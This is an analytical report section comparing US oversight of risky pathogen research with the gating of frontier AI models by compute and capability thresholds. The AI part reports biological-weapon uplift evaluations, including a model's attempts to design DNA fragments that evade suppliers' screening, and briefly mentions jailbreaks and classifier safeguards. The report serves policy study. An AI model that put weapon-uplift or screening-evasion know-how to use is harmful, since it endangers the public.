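The best reason to suspect that HHS missed cases comes from a survey described in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024). In March and April 2024, the researchers sent questions to 1,096 people, drawn from the biosafety association ABSA International and from the contacts that institutions give NIH for their IBCs. Of these, 541 (49%) answered at least some questions, and the researchers excluded 21 who worked outside the United States.

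Respondents were asked whether their workplace conducted research that "may generate" enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Of the 361 who answered, 63 (17%) said yes, 254 said no and 44 did not know. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number who said yes as 64, from at least 49 institutions. Only three institutions had ever submitted such work to HHS.

Answers differed little by sector. Excluding those who did not know, about 23% of both academic and commercial respondents said yes, compared with 16% in government, and gaps of this size could easily be chance. (The sectors did differ for DURC, which 28 of 54 government respondents reported, compared with 5 of 29 commercial ones.) Answers varied much more with the number of biosafety staff. Only 4% of respondents at institutions with one biosafety professional reported research that might generate these pathogens, compared with 32% at institutions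 with five or more.

Institutions with riskier research may hire more people to oversee it. A team of five may also recognise cases that one overworked person would miss, in which case the low figure at small institutions partly reflects poor detection. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

Epstein offers two explanations for the gap between the survey and the four reviews. Either the respondents did not know the official definition and thought the category was far broader than it is, or the policy failed to capture the vast majority of the research it was meant for. He finds neither very reassuring. Gillum and colleagues add that much of the work may have had no federal funding, in which case HHS had no authority to review it. Twenty-three of the 64 respondents who said yes worked at private organisations, though such organisations can hold federal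 grants.

There are good reasons to think the survey overstates the problem. The survey's phrase "may generate" is looser than the policy's "reasonably anticipated." Gillum and colleagues also meant their term to include potential pandemic pathogens in general, whereas the P3CO rules excluded naturally occurring viruses. A biosafety officer whose laboratory grows an unmodified SARS virus might therefore reasonably have said yes. If nine in ten of the 49 institutions were counted by mistake, about five would remain, close to HHS's three.

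That would be a surprising amount of error, though, from people whose job is to apply these rules. If they cannot tell what the category covers, they are likely to make mistakes in the other direction as well. They also rated both policies below the midpoint for reducing risk, giving the DURC policy an average of 2.80 and the P3CO policy 2.65 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In the survey, 93 of 180 academic respondents said that their institution checked experiments for dual-use concerns even when the DURC policy did not require it, as did 12 of 44 respondents from for-profit organisations. No federal count includes these checks. Gillum and colleagues did not ask what these checks found.

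### H5N1, caught at the last stage

The most famous case went to reviewers after the experiments were over. By 2011, two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. NIH had paid for both studies. Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals should publish them.

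Holtcamp reports that all 23 members of the board voted to have the journals publish the conclusions without the mutation data and the experimental details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. Researchers with a legitimate need could have the withheld material. The journals and the scientists agreed, and *Science* asked the government for a written plan for sharing it. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which ended up lasting about a year.

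The advice held for only a few months. In February the World Health Organization brought together experts in Geneva, where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented more data and others shared unpublished information about H5N1 infections. The experts preferred publishing both papers in full after a delay to publishing redacted versions sooner. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts. *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a presentation by the NIH official responsible for science policy (Patterson, 2012), records an important clarification in Fouchier's revision, that the ferret-adapted virus was not highly lethal when it spread through the air.

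The government then asked the board to reconsider in light of the revisions, the Geneva evidence and a classified security briefing. On 30 March 2012 the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's, with the majority in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions, "but not as currently written". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

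New evidence was one reason for the reversal. Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that another was that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for passing the details to those who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one. In a letter leaked to the press, which Rappert quotes, another board member complained of a bias toward finding a way "to get us out of this difficult situation" instead of a robust analysis of risks and benefits.

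The government issued the first DURC rules in the same week as the board's second vote, so it would be unfair to count H5N1 as a failure of those rules. Still, NIH had funded two of the most contentious experiments in the history of virology without any review of how someone could misuse the results. The first body to consider that question did so only after the mutations were known and the manuscripts written, when it could weigh how much of the research to publish but not whether the research should happen.

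The case also can't be used to judge the reviewers, because nobody has settled which of their two votes was right. Either the second vote let dangerous information out, or the first nearly suppressed useful science based on a mistaken view of the virus.

### Work that no committee had to see

Some worrying research went ahead because nobody with the power to stop it was required to review it. An American pharmaceutical company paid for the construction of infectious horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* uses it as an example of dual-use research that the rules for government-funded work do not cover, and puts the government's share of life-science funding at less than half.

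In other cases a reviewer objected, but the work was published anyway. In 2005 HHS asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how an attacker could poison the American milk supply. The journal published it, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open science makes people safer. HHS caught the problem before publication, but its objection did not change what readers could learn.

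Some research that later led to harm would probably have passed any committee's review. In 1943 a botany student, Arthur Galston, wrote a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later used the findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Holtcamp doubts that a dual-use review would have flagged the thesis, because it had nothing to do with weapons. A committee can only be expected to catch harms that a knowledgeable person could have foreseen.

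IBCs look for accidents, not misuse, so they need a different measure. GAO examined HHS's written procedures for reviewing pathogen research and found them broadly consistent with federal biosafety guidance, but it did not check whether anyone followed them. Accidents offer some indirect evidence. In 2014 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which should have had some of the best-run laboratories in the country, disclosed several lapses. Staff had shipped live anthrax that they thought was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. These were errors of handling and record-keeping, not attempts to engineer a pandemic virus, and a committee that approves research plans may have little chance to prevent them.

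### Little danger, good restraint or poor detection?

A low flag rate could mean that very little biology is dangerous. Reviewers looked for DURC in 734 NIH registrations and confirmed none, which supports this explanation. The director of the institute that distributed much of the money for American biodefence research also reportedly said that in recent decades nobody had concluded, looking back, that NIH had improperly funded or published a piece of research. But he was speaking for the funder about its own decisions, and the H5N1 critics plainly disagreed.

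Scientists may also remove the danger themselves before any committee sees it. In 2007 the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the National Research Council surveyed association members interested in biology. Nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research because they feared it could help bioterrorists. Some had dropped a project, and others had changed their collaborators or what they told people about the work. Only 16% of those surveyed completed the questionnaire, and people who worry about bioterrorism were probably keener to answer. But in one documented case, from 2013, researchers who had discovered a new type of botulinum toxin, for which no treatment existed, consulted federal agencies and then withheld its genetic sequence until someone could develop an antitoxin.

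A scientist who shows this kind of restraint while working alone may give up something harmless that a committee would have allowed. Such restraint also doesn't prove that formal review is unnecessary. Some of those researchers may have been careful because they expected questions from a committee or an editor.

Some evidence suggests that flags were rare because detection was poor. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research, much of it on the sort of work most likely to raise concern, yet flags remained as rare as before. When bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals, 155 replied, and only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term. Duke University concluded from its early experience that investigators were "not fully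 ready" to identify dual-use work themselves, according to slides posted online by the university association COGR. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) judged that the dual-use category had failed to mark out the research that needs extra scrutiny.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the number of flags doesn't show how much each one contributed. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags is the number of dangerous cases multiplied by the share that reviewers notice. Editors at Nature's publisher would have flagged 28 of the 74,000 submissions if 28 were dangerous and they found every one, or if 280 were dangerous and they found a tenth. Self-restraint complicates matters further by reducing the number of dangerous papers that are submitted at all.

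To estimate what reviewers missed, an independent panel could assess a random sample of unflagged papers, without knowing the earlier decision, and count how many it would have stopped. The NIH screening of IBC registrations came closest to this, but it was small. It found no confirmed case among 734, which is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one in 245. At that rate, 74,000 papers would include about 300 dangerous ones. The panel could also be wrong, or just stricter than the first reviewers. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, a 2025 study, therefore treats data on how reviewers judge projects as critical to improving the process.

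Another method would be to track what happened after approval, but misuse is so rare that there is almost nothing to track. In 1984 a cult in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars with *Salmonella*, using no advanced research. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed. If a government used published research in a secret weapons programme, outsiders might not learn of it for decades. Accidents are almost as hard to trace. None of the literature that GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from research of this kind, and seven of the eight experts it interviewed agreed. The eighth believed beyond reasonable doubt that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Even perfect knowledge of past accidents would be of little help in estimating a risk that matters only because of something that may happen once in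 a century.

Showing that review itself reduced the danger would also require a comparison group. The obvious one is similar research that nobody reviewed, such as privately funded work, but its sponsors have no duty to disclose what they do. Without that comparison, a safe record might be due to the committees, the researchers or luck. The small number of refusals in biology therefore does not prove that reviewing uses of AI would be safe and impose little burden, or that reviewers would approve everything.

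My reading of the evidence would put most weight on the P3CO cases and the survey together.

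## Why do dual-use committees fail, and have the reforms helped?

HHS reviewers changed or stopped all four proposals that reached them in seven years, so many of the failures probably happen earlier, when somebody has to decide whether a project needs review. Others happen later, when an approved project changes direction or a harmless one is delayed.

GAO made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over a decade, and agencies had carried out all but nine by December 2025. The nine included its main recommendations on P3CO review. Most of the broader reforms can so far be judged only on their design, because the 2024 policy never took effect and the review body at the centre of the July 2026 policy does not appear to have started work.

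### Scientists classify their own work

Self-identification lets the person who most wants the project to go ahead make the first decision about whether it needs review. An investigator who says yes has to write a risk–benefit analysis, wait for reviewers and perhaps lose the grant, and can avoid all of this by saying no. Even an honest investigator can make the wrong decision, since a virologist who has handled a virus for twenty years may regard an alarming experiment as routine.

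Regulators therefore depend on people coming forward. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes how an official at one institution told the Federal Select Agent Program in April 2021 about planned research that could enhance SARS-CoV-2. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) judged that such experiments could create a virus capable of causing a public health emergency, and restricted them that November. But the official had volunteered the information, and a less forthcoming institution could have started the work before the CDC knew about it.

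The 2026 policy is meant to change the incentives through signed attestations, funder checks and random audits. At the maximum audit rate of 25%, an investigator who filed four wrong attestations would have about a 68% chance of having at least one audited. That is a real deterrent to repeat offenders, but a single wrong attestation would still have a 75% chance of escaping audit. Auditors could also miss the problem if they saw only the investigator's description of the experiment. The audits have produced no results yet.

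### Vague triggers and the Wuhan grant

A vague trigger lets two honest people disagree about whether the same project needs review. The P3CO trigger depended on whether a dangerous pathogen was "reasonably anticipated", and GAO found that HHS had never set a standard for those two words. The examples that HHS pointed to for guidance mostly repeated the definition. One expert told GAO that some readers might take the words to mean "more likely than not" and others to mean "certain". An experiment with a one-in-ten chance of producing a pandemic virus would escape review on either reading, although most people would surely want it reviewed.

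HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined, yet the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had written its own guidance on how to apply them, in which it told staff to err on the side of inclusion.

The best-known dispute over the trigger concerns a grant that NIH first awarded in May 2014 to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studies diseases emerging from wildlife. HHS OIG, the department's inspector general, puts the grant at about $3.7 million through 2020, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The second year's progress report described hybrid viruses that researchers had built from SARS-like coronaviruses. NIH saw a risk and made the tenfold limit on growth a special condition of the third year's award. If a virus exceeded the limit, researchers had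 to stop that work and tell NIAID immediately.

NIH did not send the project to HHS for P3CO review. Its officials gave GAO two reasons:

- Nobody had shown that the new bat coronaviruses could infect humans, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens.
- NIH did not anticipate that the experiments would make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans.

The first reason is weak if Epstein is right that the trigger concerns the virus an experiment produces. The second reason addresses the result, but it depends on a forecast, and NIH had little to base one on. Officials told GAO that they chose growth as a warning sign because they had no good data on how virulent or transmissible these new viruses were.

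NIH was right not to refer the grant if the condition was ordinary caution about an unlikely result, but HHS should have seen the proposal if the condition was an admission that a dangerous result was foreseeable. The rules set no probability threshold or other test for deciding which reading was correct. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* treats the decision not to refer as a use of NIH's discretion and criticises NIH for giving EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply with the condition.

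GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS define "reasonably anticipated". HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, and by December 2025 it had not defined the term. The 2026 U.S. Government policy keeps the 2024 policy's standard of "non-trivial likelihood", but only to define "has the potential". Its outright ban depends instead on "substantial risk", which the policy does not define.

The new policy would probably have blocked the Wuhan grant. 虎嗅网 reports that the policy bars federal money for researchers in China, so reviewers wouldn't have to decide what the experiments might produce. An American university that proposed the same hybrids would at least have to consider whether they could infect new hosts, one of the seven listed outcomes. The policy improves coverage more than clarity. Agencies could test whether the wording is clearer by giving the same proposals to several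 committees and comparing their answers.

### Lists that miss new agents

A list of pathogens is easier to apply than a forecast, but someone has to keep it up to date. Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) pointed out that the DURC list left out the SARS and MERS viruses. One university's representative guessed that the government would eventually expand the list, but it still had 15 entries in January 2023.

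The Select Agent Program's separate list can change, but CDC officials told GAO that adding SARS-CoV-2 during the pandemic would have slowed the response. Laboratories would have had to report each time they found the virus in a patient's sample, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have worked on treatments. The law let officials waive such rules for at most 60 days.

The CDC's 2021 restriction covered only hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the older SARS virus. A year later, researchers at Boston University reported a hybrid of two SARS-CoV-2 strains, which the restriction did not cover.

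The 2026 policy drops the list of agents for federally funded research, which closes this gap on paper. But the decision then depends on someone's judgement of what an experiment might do, which brings back the problem of vague triggers. A sensible compromise would use a list to require review of the obvious cases and a broader definition to catch the rest. Something similar may emerge anyway, because the Select Agent Program keeps its own list. In 2023 the CDC sought authority to exempt a listed agent from some of the rules during an outbreak, and GAO closed its recommendation on the subject as implemented. However, the request alone doesn't show that the CDC has the authority, and the arrangement won't be properly tested until the next new pathogen appears.

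### Rules that follow federal money

Boston University also said that the federal rules did not cover its study because federal money had not paid for it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. A virus is just as dangerous when a charity or company pays for the experiment, but the government attached its dual-use rules mainly to its own grants because that was the easiest way to impose them.

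Nobody knows how much research this leaves out. White House officials could not tell GAO how much work on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded. They had focused on federal grants, which they believed funded most of it. HHS can also license a new laboratory only if the laboratory plans to use or store a listed agent, so HHS may not know that some private laboratories exist.

In 2009, GAO recommended that a single body regularly evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories as a whole. The White House disagreed, and GAO was still asking for this in January 2026. The 2026 policy takes a smaller step by requiring yearly reports from universities, which should reveal some private projects, but not those of companies that receive no federal money. An interagency group is to explore further measures for private research. Until Congress passes a law or an agency writes new regulations,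 the gap will remain for the organisations the government knows least about.

### Funders and universities review their own projects

A funding agency that refers its own project for outside review may delay or lose it, and a university may lose the grant, so either can lean toward approval even when acting in good faith. White House guidance in 2017 suggested that the reviewing office should not report to the head of the agency that wants to fund the work. HHS's review group met that standard, but the earlier step of deciding which cases to send it did not. According to HHS OIG, a NIAID committee made up of the institute's own staff and leadership handled that step.

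The outside group's recommendations were also nonbinding, according to GAO, because the National Security Council had determined that only the funding agency could decide what to fund. This seems to have done little harm in the cases GAO examined. NIAID added reporting requirements to the first two projects in line with the group's advice. GAO did not list a lack of independence among the framework's shortcomings, so the evidence for this failure is mostly about how the review was structured. Nobody has documented a case in which NIAID kept a dangerous project from HHS to protect the project.

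The reform, a single review body for all agencies, still depends on funders to refer cases and act on its advice. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk research. That board could overrule a funder, which the new body apparently can't. It might not make better decisions, though, because separating it from the funders would also separate it from much of the expertise.

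### Uneven expertise

A university with a large biosafety office and a college with one overworked officer must apply the same definitions. The 2024 survey of biosafety staff gave some reason to suspect, but could not prove, that small teams miss cases.

The funder does not necessarily catch a committee's mistakes. GAO found that NIH's grant policy refers to biosafety standards but that NIH does not monitor compliance with them. NIH relies on the CDC to monitor compliance with the rules on listed agents. A weak committee could therefore approve bad plans for years before an outsider noticed.

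Under NIH's draft biosafety policy, universities would have to describe their biosafety procedures to get an assurance approved. The separate dual-use policy requires committees to have at least five members and researchers to be trained every year. These are reasonable minimums, but five people with the right degrees may have no experience of judging misuse. A small institution may also struggle to find five experts with no stake in one another's work.

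NIH accepts that institutions will need resources and guidance, and has promised supporting materials. Repeating the survey after a few years would be useful. If small institutions identified more cases without a change in the kind of research they do, that would be decent evidence that training had helped.

### Secrecy

Committees usually get better at hard cases by comparing them with earlier ones. HHS made this difficult because it published short descriptions of the research it funded after P3CO review, but not the reviewers' qualifications or how they applied the eight principles. GAO could not judge whether the reviewers had enough technical expertise. At a public meeting in 2022, a biosafety specialist complained that it was unclear how the reviewers could tell whether an institution could do the work safely.

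Officials had good reasons for some of the secrecy. They told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. They also wanted to protect unpublished ideas and let reviewers speak candidly. But HHS also told GAO that reviewers consider an institution's record of following safety rules, and sharing that with applicants would help them prepare without endangering anyone. NIH already publishes how it selects and instructs its ordinary peer reviewers.

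Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch gave the 2024 reform an A minus for being clearer and more specific. His main disappointment was how little the public would learn about risky projects. The 2026 policy goes further by requiring the review body to name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Naming members could expose them to the same threats, and some good candidates may decline to serve. No report has appeared yet, and its value will depend on whether it gives reasons. A bare count of approvals would satisfy the policy, but other committees would learn nothing from it.

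### Approval once, then drift

Experiments change as results come in, so a project reviewed only before funding can become different from the one that was approved. The EcoHealth grant shows how this can happen even when the funder sees the danger. NIH's growth limit could work only if the researchers reported their results on time. According to the audit, as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Federal Watchdog Slams Fauci's Agency And EcoHealth Over Deal With Wuhan Lab*, the fifth-year report was due in September 2019. NIH asked for it in July 2021 and received it that August.

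When NIH read the report, it believed that one experiment had exceeded the tenfold limit. That should have prompted an immediate notice and possibly a P3CO review. EcoHealth disputed both the criticism of its timing and the claim that the experiment showed "enhanced virus growth", according to Fox News' *NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance money risky coronavirus research without proper oversight*. The inspector general stood by its recommendations. GAO reports that NIH later moved to terminate the part of the grant that went to EcoHealth's partners, after finding that EcoHealth had not monitored them adequately.

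NIH could not have acted on the result for almost two years, whoever was right about the growth. The special condition failed as a safeguard because no one enforced the reporting deadline and the two sides had not agreed in advance on how to measure growth.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended in early 2023 watching for enhanced pathogens throughout a project's life. The 2026 policy adopts this idea by requiring yearly committee checks and reports of unexpected dangerous results within 24 hours. The yearly check is the most promising part because it does not depend on the investigator raising an alarm. The 24-hour rule has the same weakness as the EcoHealth condition, which also required immediate notice, because an agency that does not follow up on a missing annual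 report may not notice a missing emergency report either.

### Over-review and the suspensions of 2025

A committee can also fail by delaying work that was never dangerous. Officials get blamed for an outbreak but rarely for a treatment that arrives late, so they have a reason to define risky research broadly. In 2014 NIH identified 21 projects with experiments covered by that year's funding pause, and only two went on to P3CO review. But Epstein notes that the pause allowed agency heads to exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

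The 40 projects suspended in 2025 are ten times as many as HHS had reviewed in the previous seven years. Besides the tuberculosis work, some antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen also had to stop, according to 虎嗅网, which carries a Chinese version of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis research can be dangerous, since an experiment could create a drug-resistant strain, but it is hard to see why an antibody study should wait more than a year for a ruling on its pandemic risk. These projects have been delayed for a long time and have not been reviewed.

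Scientists disagree about whether the July 2026 policy will make this better or worse. Lipsitch fears it could err in either direction. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, is harsher and thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease, according to a *Science* report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology also objects to the breadth of the categories. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

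The government replies that the policy targets a small group of exceptional experiments. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that "the overwhelming majority of biomedical research provides enormous benefits to society" and that the framework gives the highest scrutiny to work with extraordinary risks, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*. The policy states that it does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons. For the most dangerous experiments, a clear ban has an advantage over case-by-case review because nobody can argue for an exception.

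Lipsitch's worry seems better founded than Gronvall's claim about motive. The suspensions show that officials can halt low-risk work, but not that anyone intended to discourage the whole field. The penalties may still have that effect. A scientist who wrongly answers no could lose federal funding for five years, while one who wrongly answers yes loses some months. A cautious university will send in doubtful cases, so reviewers should miss fewer projects that need review but receive more harmless ones. If the review body is lenient, the same vague wording could let dangerous projects through.

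The policy tries to reduce delay by setting a 90-day target for reviews, and NIH's draft biosafety rules would speed up some lower-risk work. Good measures of success would be how long the 40 suspended projects wait once the review body starts, and how many of them it clears without changes.

| Failure | Main reform | Evidence that it works, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Signed attestations, funder checks, random audits | None; no audit results, and no minimum number of audits |
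| Vague triggers | A "non-trivial likelihood" standard | None; "substantial risk" is still undefined |
| Outdated lists | Broad definition of harmful agents | Closes the gap on paper; untested on a new pathogen |
| Private work left out | Yearly reports from federally funded universities | None; companies without federal money remain outside |
| Reviewing one's own projects | One review body for all agencies | None; funders set it up and make the final decision |
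| Uneven expertise | Minimum committee size, training, NIH-approved assurances | None; the assurances are only a draft |
| Secrecy | Named reviewers and annual public reports | None; no report has appeared |
| Drift after approval | Yearly checks and a duty to stop and report | None for the new rules; a similar duty failed in the EcoHealth case |
| Over-review | Time limits and lighter treatment of low-risk work | Poor so far; the 2025 suspensions continue |

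## How does model-level gating work, and why do some want uses reviewed instead?

A model-level gate needs a trigger, just as a dual-use committee does, because nobody can examine every AI model closely. Governments mostly go by the computing power used to train a model, while developers mostly test what the model can do. Both triggers have weaknesses that biologists would recognise, which are a large part of the case for reviewing uses instead.

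### Counting operations

Laws measure computing power, or compute, as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

Developers can estimate in advance where a planned model will fall. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about

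6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is well over the European line and just under the Californian one.

This advance notice is the main advantage of a compute threshold, since a regulator who relied only on tests wouldn't know which models to test. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research identifies 10²⁶ as the point at which models become likely to cause a catastrophe. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, used the same figure, which most of its supporters defended as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

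Training compute is also hard to count. Developers used to spend roughly 99% of it on teaching a model to predict text. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages, which refine the model's behaviour, at 10 to 20% of the total. If those stages made up 20% of the total for the model above, that total would rise to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would cross California's line. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count the compute that generates artificial training data, or a run that fails and has to restart. These questions have reasonable answers, but two states could pick different ones, and a company close to the line would have an incentive to prefer the lower count.

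### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold gets closer to the danger itself. Anthropic sets its thresholds in a document called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report that the company published with the model on 1 September, they amount to the following:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
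- **CB-2:** the model can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With it, a well-resourced team could design and deploy an agent that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

Anthropic set score cutoffs in advance for its automated CB-1 tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 counts as notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It was much less reliable at designing DNA fragments that could get past suppliers' screening, and met every criterion for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic was not certain that the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold but treated it as if it had.

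A model's ability to help create novel weapons is harder to test, because nobody can let it help build one to see whether the weapon works. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could offer). No specialist gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated it 0.

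In another exercise, PhD biologists worked with specialists in language models for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell those two from the others, and the best team without such an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The model seems to have substituted for scarce expertise, but the experts noticed a technical problem it had missed, and five teams are too few for firm conclusions. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. The model produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

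### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Three weeks later Anthropic faced the same question with Claude Opus 5.5. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), its results in this area differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and released it on 22 September with the same expanded biology safeguards it had put on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

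Outsiders played a limited part in this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two external evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, had access for ten business days under an unpaid agreement and looked only at whether the model might speed up AI research. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR's work is useful evidence about one risk, but not an independent check on the biology decision.

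Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of the model's biology exercises. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In a task on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

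Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. He is right to ask, because the estimated time saving nearly doubled in seven weeks, and an outsider cannot tell how large a saving would be too large. He also doubts that this kind of testing will give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. HHS had a similar problem with "reasonably anticipated", which sounded like a standard but left the decision to whoever applied it.

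The wording of the threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 of the policy instead requires that the model could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic, which wrote the new wording and wants to release the model, calls the change a clarification. It may be one, but the new threshold appears harder to meet.

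A similar dispute concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One of the company's tests is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that, days before he wrote, METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. He thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the threshold. When an estimate is that close to a threshold, the developer's choice of measure can decide the outcome. The developer is then judging whether its own work crosses the threshold, as a virologist does under self-identification.

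Both biology decisions determined which safeguards a model needed, and neither kept a model off the market. For a model with CB-1 abilities, the safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen requests as they arrive), rewards for people who report flaws, rapid responses to "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting past the safeguards) and protection of the weights from theft. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that pass a check can apply for Mythos, which is called trusted access.

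### What governments can refuse in December 2026

A developer that decides whether to release its own models has the most reason to approve a release when the model is valuable, so it matters whether anyone else can block it. Under the AI Act, a developer does not need permission to release a general-purpose model, but the European Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The American state laws mainly require developers to disclose information.

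*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way of generating evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check the claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Much still depends on how California carries it out, including how detailed companies' published frameworks must be and what officials do with incident reports. None of this gives the government power to refuse a model, but disclosure can still restrain a developer, because a company that breaks a published promise is easier to sue or shame.

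Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), the bill would use the 10²⁶ threshold, which officials could adjust, and place heavier duties on larger developers. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers to assess their governance and safeguards. The government would license the verifiers rather than the models, so the bill relies on disclosure and inspection.

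A tougher draft is under negotiation in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the tests.

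Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants models gated even earlier. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* in November 2026. He opposes a general pause, but would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

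| Measure | Status | Can the government refuse a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, by ordering restriction, withdrawal or recall; no prior approval |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No; disclosure, with official checks |
| New York and Illinois laws | Passed; similar to California's | No; mainly disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | No such power among its main provisions |
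| Senate draft | No text by mid-September 2026 | Yes, subject to challenge in court |
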